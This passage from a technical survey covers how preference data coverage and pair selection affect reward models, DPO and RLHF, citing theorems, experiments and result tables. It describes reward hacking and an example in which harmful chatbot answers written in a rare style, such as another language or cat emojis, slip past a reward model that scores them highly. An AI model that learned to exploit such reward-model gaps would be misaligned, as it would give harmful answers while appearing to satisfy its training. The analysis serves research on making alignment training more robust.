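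If every possible answer has some probability of appearing in the data, then a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. As the average error approaches zero, the model has to approach the true reward everywhere, and eventually the two agree on the best policy. The trouble is how small ε must be. With one prompt and one answer to it, the condition that Fluri and colleagues proved sufficient comes to

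ε < p × L / √2

where p is the rarest answer's share of the data. An answer's error counts towards the average only in proportion to its share, so the cheapest way for a reward model to be dangerously wrong is to put all its error on the rarest answer. If that answer makes up a millionth of the data and the acceptable regret is 0.1, the average error has to be below seven hundred-millionths of the reward range. A better proof would hardly help, because the bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

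In practice, a developer cannot keep reducing a reward model's error and has to accept some fixed level of it. Suppose a bad policy has regret of at least L, and all the answers it gives make up less than ε of the data. A reward model could be exactly right about every other answer and give the bad policy's answers the top score. Its average error would be below ε, but the bad policy would be optimal for it, so the data distribution is unsafe.

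Adding data on that policy's answers takes probability away from other answers, so it is sometimes impossible to cover every bad policy well enough. If ε is 1% and a hundred bad policies have no answers in common, at least one of them must have 1% of the data or less. In general, no distribution is safe once there are 1/ε such policies.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem, because the optimal policy multiplies old probabilities by e^(r/λ). For an answer with starting probability p to take half of the policy's probability, the reward model must overrate it by about λ ln(1/p), if it rates all other answers equally. With λ = 0.1 and p at one in a billion, that is 2.1 points. If the answer is a thousand times rarer, the reward model must overrate it by only 0.7 points more, while the mistake adds almost a thousand times less to the average error. Fluri and colleagues proved a version of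 this for RLHF, in which data sampled from the starting policy are unsafe if every prompt has some bad answer that the starting policy gives with low enough probability.

In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates the result with a chatbot. Its developer trains a reward model to score refusals of dangerous requests high and harmful answers low. But a harmful answer can be written in very many styles, for example in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one of these styles will hardly appear in the data. A reward model can score harmful answers in that style high with almost no effect on its measured error, and the policy may then learn to give them. If each style has its own bad policy, there could be enough bad policies to make every dataset unsafe.

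Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. It treats the training procedure as a black box and ignores how likely any particular reward model is. They call their results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses, and they expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. For example, a reward model that has learned to score harmful answers low in twenty languages will probably do so in a twenty-first. The theorems also assume that optimisation finds the exact optimum, whereas a training run can reinforce only the answers it samples. An answer with a probability of one in a billion may never come up, unless the policy approaches it gradually through more likely ones. The theorems do not estimate how often real reward models fail in this way.

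### Good answers that look bad

Scarce data can also make a good answer look bad. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking. In Type I, a poorly covered bad option looks good by chance, as option 3 did. In Type II, a poorly covered good option looks bad by chance, and training steers the policy away from it even though the policy already favoured it. Type II is easier to overlook because the policy's answers get worse without becoming strange.

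Rashidinejad and Tian studied methods related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of the reward, DPO uses a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. They constructed three-option problems with true rewards between 0 and 1. In one, DPO and three of its variants lose more than 0.15 of reward because a bad option looks good. In another, DPO and four variants lose more than 0.1 because a good option looks bad. Each failure has a probability of at least 10%, however large the dataset is. The 10% is the 37% chance that a rare option appears exactly once, multiplied by the 27% chance that its label is wrong. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' example, these problems keep the fitted scores within fixed limits, so infinite scores cannot be the cause.

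Some of these methods penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, but they still fail because staying close to the starting policy does not keep the policy close to the data. Developers often train on pairs that other models wrote, so the data can differ from what the starting policy produces. In the Type I example, the starting policy chooses all three options equally often, but the data hardly cover the bad one. The policy can therefore shift towards the bad option without moving far from where it began.

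Pessimism means deliberately scoring poorly covered answers low. This protects against bad answers that look good, but it also marks down good answers with few labels. To protect those good answers, Rashidinejad and Tian gradually move the labels of rare pairs towards the starting policy's preferences, whereas iterative data smoothing moves them towards a tie. If the starting policy is good, sparse labels that are misleading by chance then do little damage.

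They combined this with a pessimistic objective and tested it on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B. With about 7,000 pairs written by other models, the trained policy won 31.5% of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo after a correction for length, while DPO's policy won 18.5%. With pairs from the starting model itself, the figures were 47.2% and 40.9%. The advantage was about twice as large when the data matched the starting policy less well, as the coverage view would predict. With about 61,000 pairs, however, the advantage was 4.5 points for other models' pairs and 4.8 for the model's own. The starting models also differed, and the new method handles length differently from DPO, so these results support the theory only loosely.

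### How much coverage each training method needs

The guarantees so far ask for data on nearly everything. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, showed that the requirement depends on the training method. They assumed that the labelled answers come from the starting policy and defined two conditions:

- Global coverage holds with constant C if no policy whatsoever gives any answer more than C times as often as the starting policy does. Since some policy always gives the same answer, every possible answer must have a starting probability of at least 1/C.
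- Partial coverage asks the same only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy.

They proved that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the starting policy gives only the first two. The implicit rewards for these two are both only 0.01 too low. With a KL weight of 0.1, their combined probability is then e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. No preference pair contains that answer, so DPO's loss does not penalise this. The KL divergence is infinite because the starting policy never gave the third answer. Real language models give every answer some tiny probability, so the divergence would not be infinite, but probability can leak to unlabelled answers in the same way.

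For RLHF with a separate reward model, partial coverage is enough as long as the reward model's scores have a fixed limit. The KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples, so it penalises any unusual answer the policy starts to give. With unlimited scores, the third answer could make RLHF fail too. Developers commonly clip or rescale scores, so the condition is realistic.

If scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/λ. Its loss of reward is then at most proportional to C × √(mean squared error), where C is the coverage constant for policies within that KL limit. C can be very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit on KL is 20, and the optimal policy could give an answer up to e^20 (about 485 million) times as often as before. Partial coverage is therefore a weaker condition than global coverage, but not always a mild one. Song and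 colleagues' guarantee is also compatible with Fluri and colleagues' pessimistic results, because when an answer can become that much more frequent, the guarantee is useful only if the average error is tiny.

Song and colleagues tested how much the policy's own samples matter by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on those samples, which needed no labels. For a summarisation model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49.

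Single-policy coverage is a still weaker condition, requiring the data to represent only the answers of one good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that choosing the option with the highest estimate requires accurate estimates for all options, because a single overestimate can lead to a bad choice, whereas choosing the one with the highest lower confidence bound requires only that a good option be well covered. Song and colleagues conjectured that a KL penalty alone could not make single-policy coverage sufficient.

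Later work partly supports their conjecture. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proved that single-policy coverage is sufficient with a KL penalty and no pessimism, because the penalty keeps every possible optimum within a bounded ratio of the starting policy. However, Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, points out that such a guarantee becomes exponentially weaker as the reward range divided by λ grows. Liu also constructed a case with a small λ and many rarely seen options, where plain estimates can lose a constant fraction of the attainable reward but pessimistic ones do not. That case uses directly observed rewards, so the conjecture is still open for preferences.

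| Coverage | Answers that the data must represent | Methods for which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All possible answers | DPO |
| Partial | Answers of all policies within a KL limit | RLHF with limited scores |
| Single-policy | Answers of one good policy | Pessimistic methods, or a KL penalty that is large relative to the reward range |

### Choosing pairs with a finite budget

A developer with a budget for 10,000 labels must choose which pairs to send to annotators. In the three-option example, the coverage view implies that nine of the thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 should be replaced with comparisons of options 1 and 3. With ten comparisons of options 1 and 3 instead of one, the probability that option 3 wins more than half of them falls from 27% to about 3%.

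That advice works because the developer has a list of the options. Nobody has a list of all possible answers to a prompt, and it would be far too long to label. Spreading the labels evenly would not help either. The rarest of N answers has a share of at most 1/N, so the error allowed by the bound shrinks as N grows. For optimisation without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also derived exact conditions for a safe distribution, as linear inequalities on the answers' shares. But the coefficients depend on the true reward, so a developer who could compute them would not need the labels.

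To get further, theorists have to assume something about how answers resemble one another. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, as in the example with accuracy and length. The labels then have to determine only d weights instead of a separate score for every answer. A 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz guarantees that the data can be chosen so that the uncertainty of the worst-estimated score depends only on d, however many answers there are.

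Kim, Yun and colleagues adapted this theorem to preferences in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). Their method computes a set of prompts and answers before training, takes half of the labelled data from it and half from the current policy, and finishes in two rounds. The number of labels it needs grows with d but not with the coverage constant. They proved that methods using only a fixed dataset from the starting policy need a number of labels that grows in proportion to that constant in the worst case. A well-chosen set of pairs can therefore make up for a starting policy with poor coverage, if the features are right.

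Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address the budget directly. Generating answers is cheap and labelling them is expensive, so they generate a large pool and label only selected pairs. They proved upper and lower bounds on how far a policy trained with DPO falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single quantity,

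trace(I · Σ⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of labels. The matrix I measures how strongly the policy depends on each direction in which the weights could be wrong, and Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction. A good selection puts its labels where the policy is sensitive. In the example with accuracy and length, pairs of a correct longer answer and a wrong shorter one reveal only the sum of the two weights, so the theory rules out a dataset of nothing else. It also rules out a pool of near-duplicates, from which no number of labels would reveal some of the directions.

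The ideal selection again depends on the unknown true reward, but here Han and colleagues can approximate it by computing the matrices from the starting policy. They proved that the result is close to ideal if the best policy is not far from the starting one. In simulations, the approximation did almost as well as the ideal and better than random pairs. Drawing pairs according to the starting policy's own probabilities did poorly and barely improved with more labels. This method is close to the usual practice of sampling two answers and labelling them, but the simulated starting policies were very uneven, so most of the labels went to the same few answers.

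The method also helped real language models. In one test, the researchers used it to select half of a pool of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting policy won more often than one trained on an arbitrary half. The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

Both approaches to choosing pairs take the features as given. If the model has no feature that distinguishes the cat-emoji style, neither method can target that style for labelling. Han and colleagues' pool also comes from the starting policy, so a style that appears only after heavy optimisation will probably be missing from it. A developer can use the theory to divide a labelling budget among known kinds of answer, but needs some other method to find unknown kinds, such as labelling what the policy produces during training.

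Coverage also does not determine whether to collect comparisons with a clear winner or near-ties. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Han and colleagues' criterion scores a pair by how the features of its two answers differ, regardless of how evenly annotators would split. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also uses the statistics of experimental design, but favours near-ties because it treats the most ambiguous pairs as the most informative to label.

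## The case for labelling close comparisons

Han and colleagues' criterion favours pairs whose answers differ in ways that matter to the policy. Active learning instead picks pairs whose outcome the current reward model cannot predict. Its supporters argue that labels are expensive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives the example of medical answers, where each label may need an expert's careful judgement. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison yields at most one bit of information. It yields far less if the model already gives one answer a 99% chance of winning, because the label will almost certainly confirm the prediction. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about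 either player's strength.

On this view, a developer should train a rough reward model, have annotators label the pairs it cannot rank, retrain it and repeat. Christiano and colleagues selected video clips in a similar way in 2017.

### Why uncertain pairs move the model more

Write g for the estimated reward gap in favour of the answer that the annotator preferred. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss, −ln σ(g), is

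−(1 − σ(g))

Each label therefore pushes the reward gap towards the annotator's choice, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the opposite choice. A label has almost no effect if it confirms a confident prediction and a large effect if it contradicts one. If the model's probabilities are right, the expected strength before labelling is 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of the answers.

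| Estimated gap | Push if the label agrees | Push if the label disagrees | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

On average, a pair that the model rates as tied shifts the model's scores more than five times as much as a pair with an estimated gap of 3.

However, a label's effect on the network's weights also depends on how the two answers differ. If they are near-duplicates, changing any weight changes both scores by almost the same amount, so the label barely changes the weights even though the gap between the scores is close to zero.

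Even when each label pushes the scores strongly, the model learns from the labels only where its predicted probability is wrong. The average net push is the true probability that annotators choose an answer minus the model's probability. If two answers are equally good and the model scores them equally, half the labels push the gap between the scores up and half push it down, all with strength 0.5. After a hundred labels, the scores are on average where they started.

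### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model may predict 50% for two reasons. The answers may be equally good, in which case annotators will keep splitting evenly no matter how many labels the developer buys. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may lack data on whatever separates the answers, even though nearly all annotators would agree on which is better. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a single label can remove much of it.

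*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) shows how a method for selecting comparisons can confuse uninformative questions with useful ones. A robot learns what a person wants by showing them two possible movements and asking which is better. In one question, both movements are equally good whatever the person wants, so the reply reveals nothing. In another, the reply depends on what the person wants and is easy to give. An established method called volume removal rates both questions as equally useful because it considers only how uncertain the robot is about the reply. In the paper's experiments, it produced pairs of movements that were almost indistinguishable.

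*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) solves this problem by maximising information gain. The developer keeps several candidate reward models that are all plausible given the labels so far, and computes for each pair

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

Here H is the entropy of the label, which is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. The subtracted term is how unsure the annotator would be if a given candidate were the true reward, averaged over the candidates. A pair scores high if the label is hard to predict but the annotator would be confident in giving it.

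In the earlier example, labels that always compared a correct, longer answer with a wrong, shorter one could not separate the weights on accuracy and length. Suppose two candidates remain and are equally likely. One gives accuracy a weight of 4 and ignores length, while the other gives length a weight of 4 and ignores accuracy. The table shows the probability each assigns to the answer listed first.

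| Pair | Accuracy candidate | Length candidate | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, length 1; correct, length 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Correct, length 1; wrong, length 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| Correct, length 2; correct, length 1 | 50% | 98% | 74% | 0.26 bits |
| Correct, length 1; wrong, length 2 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 0.87 bits |

One label on the bottom pair nearly determines which candidate is right, while a label on the top pair gives no information. If the annotator picks the short correct answer in the bottom pair, the probability of the accuracy candidate rises from 50% to 98%. Selecting the predictions closest to 50% would still treat the two pairs as equally good. The bottom pair is close only in the model's average prediction. Its true gap is large, so annotators would find the choice clear.

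Information gain measures only disagreement among the candidates. If every candidate had learned to score answers by length, they would all confidently predict the wrong winner for the bottom pair, and its information gain would be zero. This is a serious weakness if the labelled data are narrow, because candidates trained on them may well have learned the same shortcut.

It is also hard to obtain good candidates for a large network. To get them, developers usually train several networks or switch off random parts of one. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty in a small number of directions in which the weights can vary, and can draw as many candidates as they need. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more labels than rival methods to learn preferences, and much less computing time. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about as well as the rivals' policies.

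### How close the pairs should be

Shen and colleagues use Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines the reward model's weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each pair contributes p(1 − p) times the squared difference in features, where p is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other (with several features, the square becomes a matrix). A near-tie brings p(1 − p) close to its maximum, but if the two answers are similar, the feature difference is small, which reduces the pair's contribution.

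If two answers differ by x on a single feature with a true weight of 1, one label contributes x²p(1 − p) of information about that weight, where p is the probability that annotators choose the better answer. The contribution is 0.0025 at x = 0.1 and 0.20 at x = 1, peaks at 0.44 when x is about 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at x = 5. One label at the peak, where annotators choose the better answer 92% of the time, therefore gives as much information as about 175 labels at x = 0.1. So even by the statistics behind active learning, fairly clear comparisons can be more informative than close ones.

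Near-ties are more useful when the answers differ in several ways that cancel out. If a rude but accurate answer ties with a polite but slightly inaccurate one, the label helps determine how much politeness is worth relative to accuracy. Labelling a tie between two equally polite and accurate answers does not help determine this.

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on chatbot answers, using features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Gold reward models served as annotators. Their preferred method chooses a batch of pairs that together give the most Fisher information, which discourages redundant pairs. With the same number of labels, reward models learned more from these batches than from pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, and the results varied less between runs. The closest-to-50% method improved most when annotators could compare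 answers to different prompts, perhaps because answers with similar scores then differ in more ways.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* favours near-ties more strongly. It scores each pair by the width of the confidence interval around its estimated gap minus the size of that gap, and labels the pair with the highest score. A pair is settled once its interval excludes zero. Its score is then negative, so it gets no more labels while any other pair is unsettled. Suppose nine unrelated pairs have a true gap of 1 and a tenth has a gap of 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair grows roughly with one over the gap squared, so if a gap of 1 takes one unit of labels, a gap of 0.1 takes about 100. Labelling all ten pairs equally often until every one is settled takes about 1,000 units, while dropping each pair once it is settled takes about 109.

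On human-labelled data about helpfulness and harmlessness, this rule led to better predictions of unseen labels than five other methods, including random selection. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gap did worse at first but almost caught up later. In a synthetic test, that method did worst of all. Of the 100 pairs in that test, 40 were near-ties that all differed in much the same way. The method concentrated on those and left other directions uncertain.

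The rule is efficient at ordering every pair correctly, but doing so does not necessarily make a reward model safe to optimise. In the ten-pair example, 100 of the 109 units go to a pair where choosing the worse answer lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. In a test with best-of-8 sampling, two independent reward models generally gave higher scores to the answers chosen with the new rule, though some confidence intervals included zero. Best-of-8 has a KL divergence of only about 1.2, far below the range that Gao and colleagues explored, so the test applies too little optimisation to show whether close comparisons prevent over-optimisation.

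### Selecting by small implicit reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, studied which pairs to train on when the data is already labelled. They scored both answers in each pair using the implicit rewards of a Llama 3 model that other researchers had trained with DPO. They kept the 10% of pairs in which the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected answer's by the least. They justify this choice with the gradient argument above, since DPO's loss has the same form, and with the fact that the label's entropy is highest when the gap is zero.

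They used one dataset of human preferences, SHP, and three synthetic ones, each with between 61,000 and 385,000 pairs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on each selection and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy on the same selection using DPO. The table gives the reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench and the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

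| Dataset | Accuracy, smallest-gap 10% | Accuracy, random 10% | Accuracy, all pairs | Win rate, smallest-gap 10% | Win rate, random 10% | Win rate, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

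The selected tenth beat a random tenth every time. But for reward models, training on the full dataset was still better on three of the four datasets. The largest loss was in reasoning on Skywork, where accuracy was 61.4% with the selected pairs and 83.5% with all of them. For policies, the selected tenth matched or beat the full dataset. On Skywork, though, a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so some of that gain came from training on less data.

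The lowest-scoring pairs are not necessarily close, because the gap is signed and is most negative where the Llama model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. The gradient argument favours these pairs over ties, since the push approaches 1 as the gap becomes more negative. Some of these pairs correct the model's mistakes, and others are labelling errors.

Another result suggests that labelling errors are common at the extreme. The reward model's accuracy fell to 62.8% when it was trained on only the lowest 5% of SHP. That subset still has about 19,000 pairs, while 7,700 selected pairs from Skywork were enough to reach 75.9%. The datasets differ in other ways, but Swayamdipta and colleagues also found many labelling errors among the examples on which their model was least confident.

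The method needs a label to compute the signed gap, so it cannot reduce the amount of annotation. It does reduce training time. On Skywork, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on everything. Qi and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about which labelled pairs to train on, but only indirect evidence about which pairs to send to annotators.

### Recent tests of selection before labelling

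In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) selected pairs before labelling them. They generated answers with 30 language models and used another language model as the annotator. One of their methods, InfoMax, selects the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities. It raised reward model accuracy by 29.7 percentage points over the untrained starting point, while random selection raised it by 27.8. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as insignificant. InfoMax was clearly worse for policies trained with DPO, with an average gain of 1.6 points across four benchmarks, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. Methods that selected pairs with large predicted gaps did better than both.

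*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found almost no benefit from active selection. The study applied DPO repeatedly to policies of up to 7 billion parameters, labelling new answers from the policy each time. Active selection did not consistently win more comparisons than random selection, and it took about 20 times as long per cycle. But this is weak evidence against close comparisons, because the method first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest estimated gaps. The extra time would also matter less if the annotators were human experts rather than models. Oh, Lee and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the policy's own answers are already varied and relevant.

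### Confusing Minigrid and full rankings

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately built a misleading feature into the data, which none of the experiments above did. Their Confusing Minigrid is a set of six tasks in a simple grid world. In three of them, the agent has to reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful runs end with the agent standing at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward still water. A policy trained on that reward may stop anywhere, not just at the goal. At most a tenth of the recorded runs had low returns, so the data contained few counterexamples.

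All methods had the same budget, 300 comparisons for the easier tasks. The baseline used random pairs, and another method selected pairs by information gain. Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, used half its comparisons on random pairs and half to build a ranking of runs. It repeatedly selected the run whose place in the ranking would be most informative and collected comparisons with runs already ranked until it found that place. It then added the implied comparisons with all the other ranked runs to the training data.

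The table gives the average true return of the final policies over five runs, and the p-value for IMPEC's improvement on the baseline.

| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a changing goal | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
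| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

Selecting pairs by information gain was worse than random selection on four tasks, but none of the differences were statistically significant. IMPEC had a higher average than both on every task, but the evidence is weak because only one p-value was below 0.05. Most of the difference came from how often a method learned the wrong goal. On the Lava task, the standard deviation was 12.83 with random pairs and 1.97 with IMPEC. In another test with 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice, while random pairs and information gain each failed six times.

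A ranking includes many clear comparisons that pairwise selection leaves out. IMPEC ranks up to 30 runs, which form 435 pairs if none are tied, and only 29 of those pairs are neighbours in the ranking. With perfectly reliable answers, about 110 comparisons are enough to sort the list. The rest can be inferred, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Many of the inferred comparisons are clear because they are between runs far apart in the ranking.

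Selecting pairs by information gain tends to leave out such pairs because the candidate models already predict the same winner. When the data contain a misleading feature, they may do so for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent stops in the wrong place, so the water is still but the return is low. Among random pairs, this run might appear in only one comparison, like option 3 in Zhu and colleagues' example. A ranking compares it with up to 29 other runs, and every better run with rippling water contradicts the rule that still water is good.

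This explanation is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. When Chen and colleagues removed the implied comparisons and kept the ones made during sorting, failures rose from two to three out of 25, which could easily be chance. Sorting already compares each run with several others, which may account for much of the benefit.

Ranking also depends on reliable annotators. A wrong judgement early in the search can put a run far from its proper place and reverse many implied comparisons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and kept the noise low. The risk is smaller when an annotator sees all the answers together, as in Ouyang and colleagues' rankings of up to nine. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 labelled pairs, eight between neighbours and 28 wider, and if the annotator swaps two neighbours, only one label is wrong.

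## The case for training on clear comparisons

Ranking answers adds clear comparisons to a dataset as a by-product. Other researchers recommend choosing clear pairs on purpose and leaving out close ones, because labels on close pairs are so noisy. A small model may also be unable to learn what separates two similar answers, even if every label is right.

### Label noise and the size of the scores

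Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested this advice on separate reward models. They trained an initial reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and sorted the pairs of answers by the gap it estimated between them. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps and optimised policies against them with PPO. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those annotators had preferred in a test set.

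| Starting model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, best random subset | Win rate, best wide-gap subset | Share kept in the wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Reporting only the best of several subset sizes inflates the results in both subset columns, but the wide-gap subsets beat random ones at nearly every size. Lin and colleagues found that keeping 50–60% of the data worked best. They suspect that with less data the reward model learns too simple a preference. When they kept the pairs with the narrowest gaps instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

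The proposed explanation starts from the fact that most pairs have only one label. Training treats the recorded winner as certain, although annotators would choose it only with probability p, and the mismatch is smaller when p is close to 1. The derivation is less convincing than the experiments, because its formula multiplies the average of (1 − p)² by the average squared gap, and a wider gap lowers the first factor but raises the second. For a single pair that the model scores correctly, the product is zero at a tie and peaks at a gap of about 1.3.

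Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give a different reason in *Less is More*. Random errors of judgement make the fitted weights too small. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 2, but annotators perceive it as 0 half the time and as 4 the other half. They then choose the better answer 74% of the time, and the gap that best fits their choices is only 1.05. Selecting pairs with wide estimated gaps makes the weights larger, because errors have exaggerated some of those gaps. Deng and colleagues regard this inflation as useful compensation for the shrinkage. They also warn that if the model can order all the selected pairs correctly, the weights can keep growing, so training needs early stopping or regularisation.

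Inflated scores also strengthen optimisation, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the reward models had similar accuracy on unseen pairs whichever subset they were trained on, but those trained on wide-gap pairs predicted larger gaps. Unless the training code rescaled the scores, some of the higher win rate may have come from the policy moving further from its starting point rather than from the reward model ranking answers better.

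### Dropping the pairs that models learn last

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, asked whether some pairs are too hard for a given model. They trained policies with DPO and recorded, for each of 300 unseen pairs, the step after which the implicit reward for the preferred answer stayed more than 0.4 above that for the other answer. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets of the data, learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty is at least partly a property of the pair.

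Tracking every pair in this way would take a lot of compute, so the team used validation loss as a substitute. They split the dataset in half, trained a reference model on each half, and computed the DPO loss on each pair with the model that had not seen it. They did this for three random splits and averaged the results. The rank correlation with the learning order was above 0.92 for all four models. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, from easy to difficult.

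A Mistral-7B model trained with Selective DPO on the easy half of UltraFeedback won 28.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and a Llama-3-8B model won 25.3%. With ordinary DPO on all the pairs, the corresponding figures were 12.5% and 15.5%. Those DPO figures came from an earlier paper, but in matched runs with four models, performance also dropped when training included the difficult pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

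Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabelled. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, performance did not recover. But flipping could fail to help even if many of the labels were random or wrong. If annotators would split evenly on a pair, its label is random before and after flipping, and if 30% of the labels are wrong, flipping all of them makes 70% wrong. A better test used another reward model, ArmoRM, to identify likely labelling errors and flipped only those labels. The length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama, far less than with Selective DPO, which reached 27.1% and 24.9%. Plain labelling errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but random labels remain a possibility.

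The evidence that model capacity matters comes from Qwen models trained on about 7,000 pairs sorted from easy to difficult. The model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, compared with 71% for the model with 7 billion and 81% for the model with 14 billion. Larger models might also tolerate noisy labels better, which would produce the same trend.

### Hard pairs are not always close pairs

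Validation loss was a poor guide to the reward gap. When the team divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult, the gaps that ArmoRM and GPT-4 assigned overlapped heavily across the three groups. In the easiest pairs, the rejected answer was babble full of stage directions such as "giggle" and "bounce". Pairs around the point where performance began to decline included adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one and translating Japanese into Filipino. The addition is a clear comparison, because one sum is right and the other wrong, but it is hard for a small model. In one of the most difficult pairs, annotators had supposedly preferred a gushing paragraph about World Cup tickets to the correct answer, "Yes."

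A high validation loss means a pair contradicts what the model learned from the rest of the data. Sometimes the label is wrong, as it probably is in the World Cup example. But a model that had learned to score answers by length would also have a high loss on pairs where a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. If such pairs were rare, Selective DPO would discard the examples that could correct the length weight.

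There are signs of this. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Selective DPO, tends to favour longer answers. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reran it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but its length-corrected rate was slightly lower than DPO's, at 8.9% against 9.4%. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama, its length-corrected rate was only 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO. Pang and colleagues may not have found the best settings for Selective DPO, and the original tests showed length-corrected gains.

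Math performance also fell in one case. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing mathematical pairs and the model's tendency to give correct answers in the wrong format.

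### Difficulty measured by an oracle

*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, comes closer to testing clear comparisons directly. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth, and define difficulty as the gap between its scores for the two answers. They compared selections of examples for training reward models, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other.

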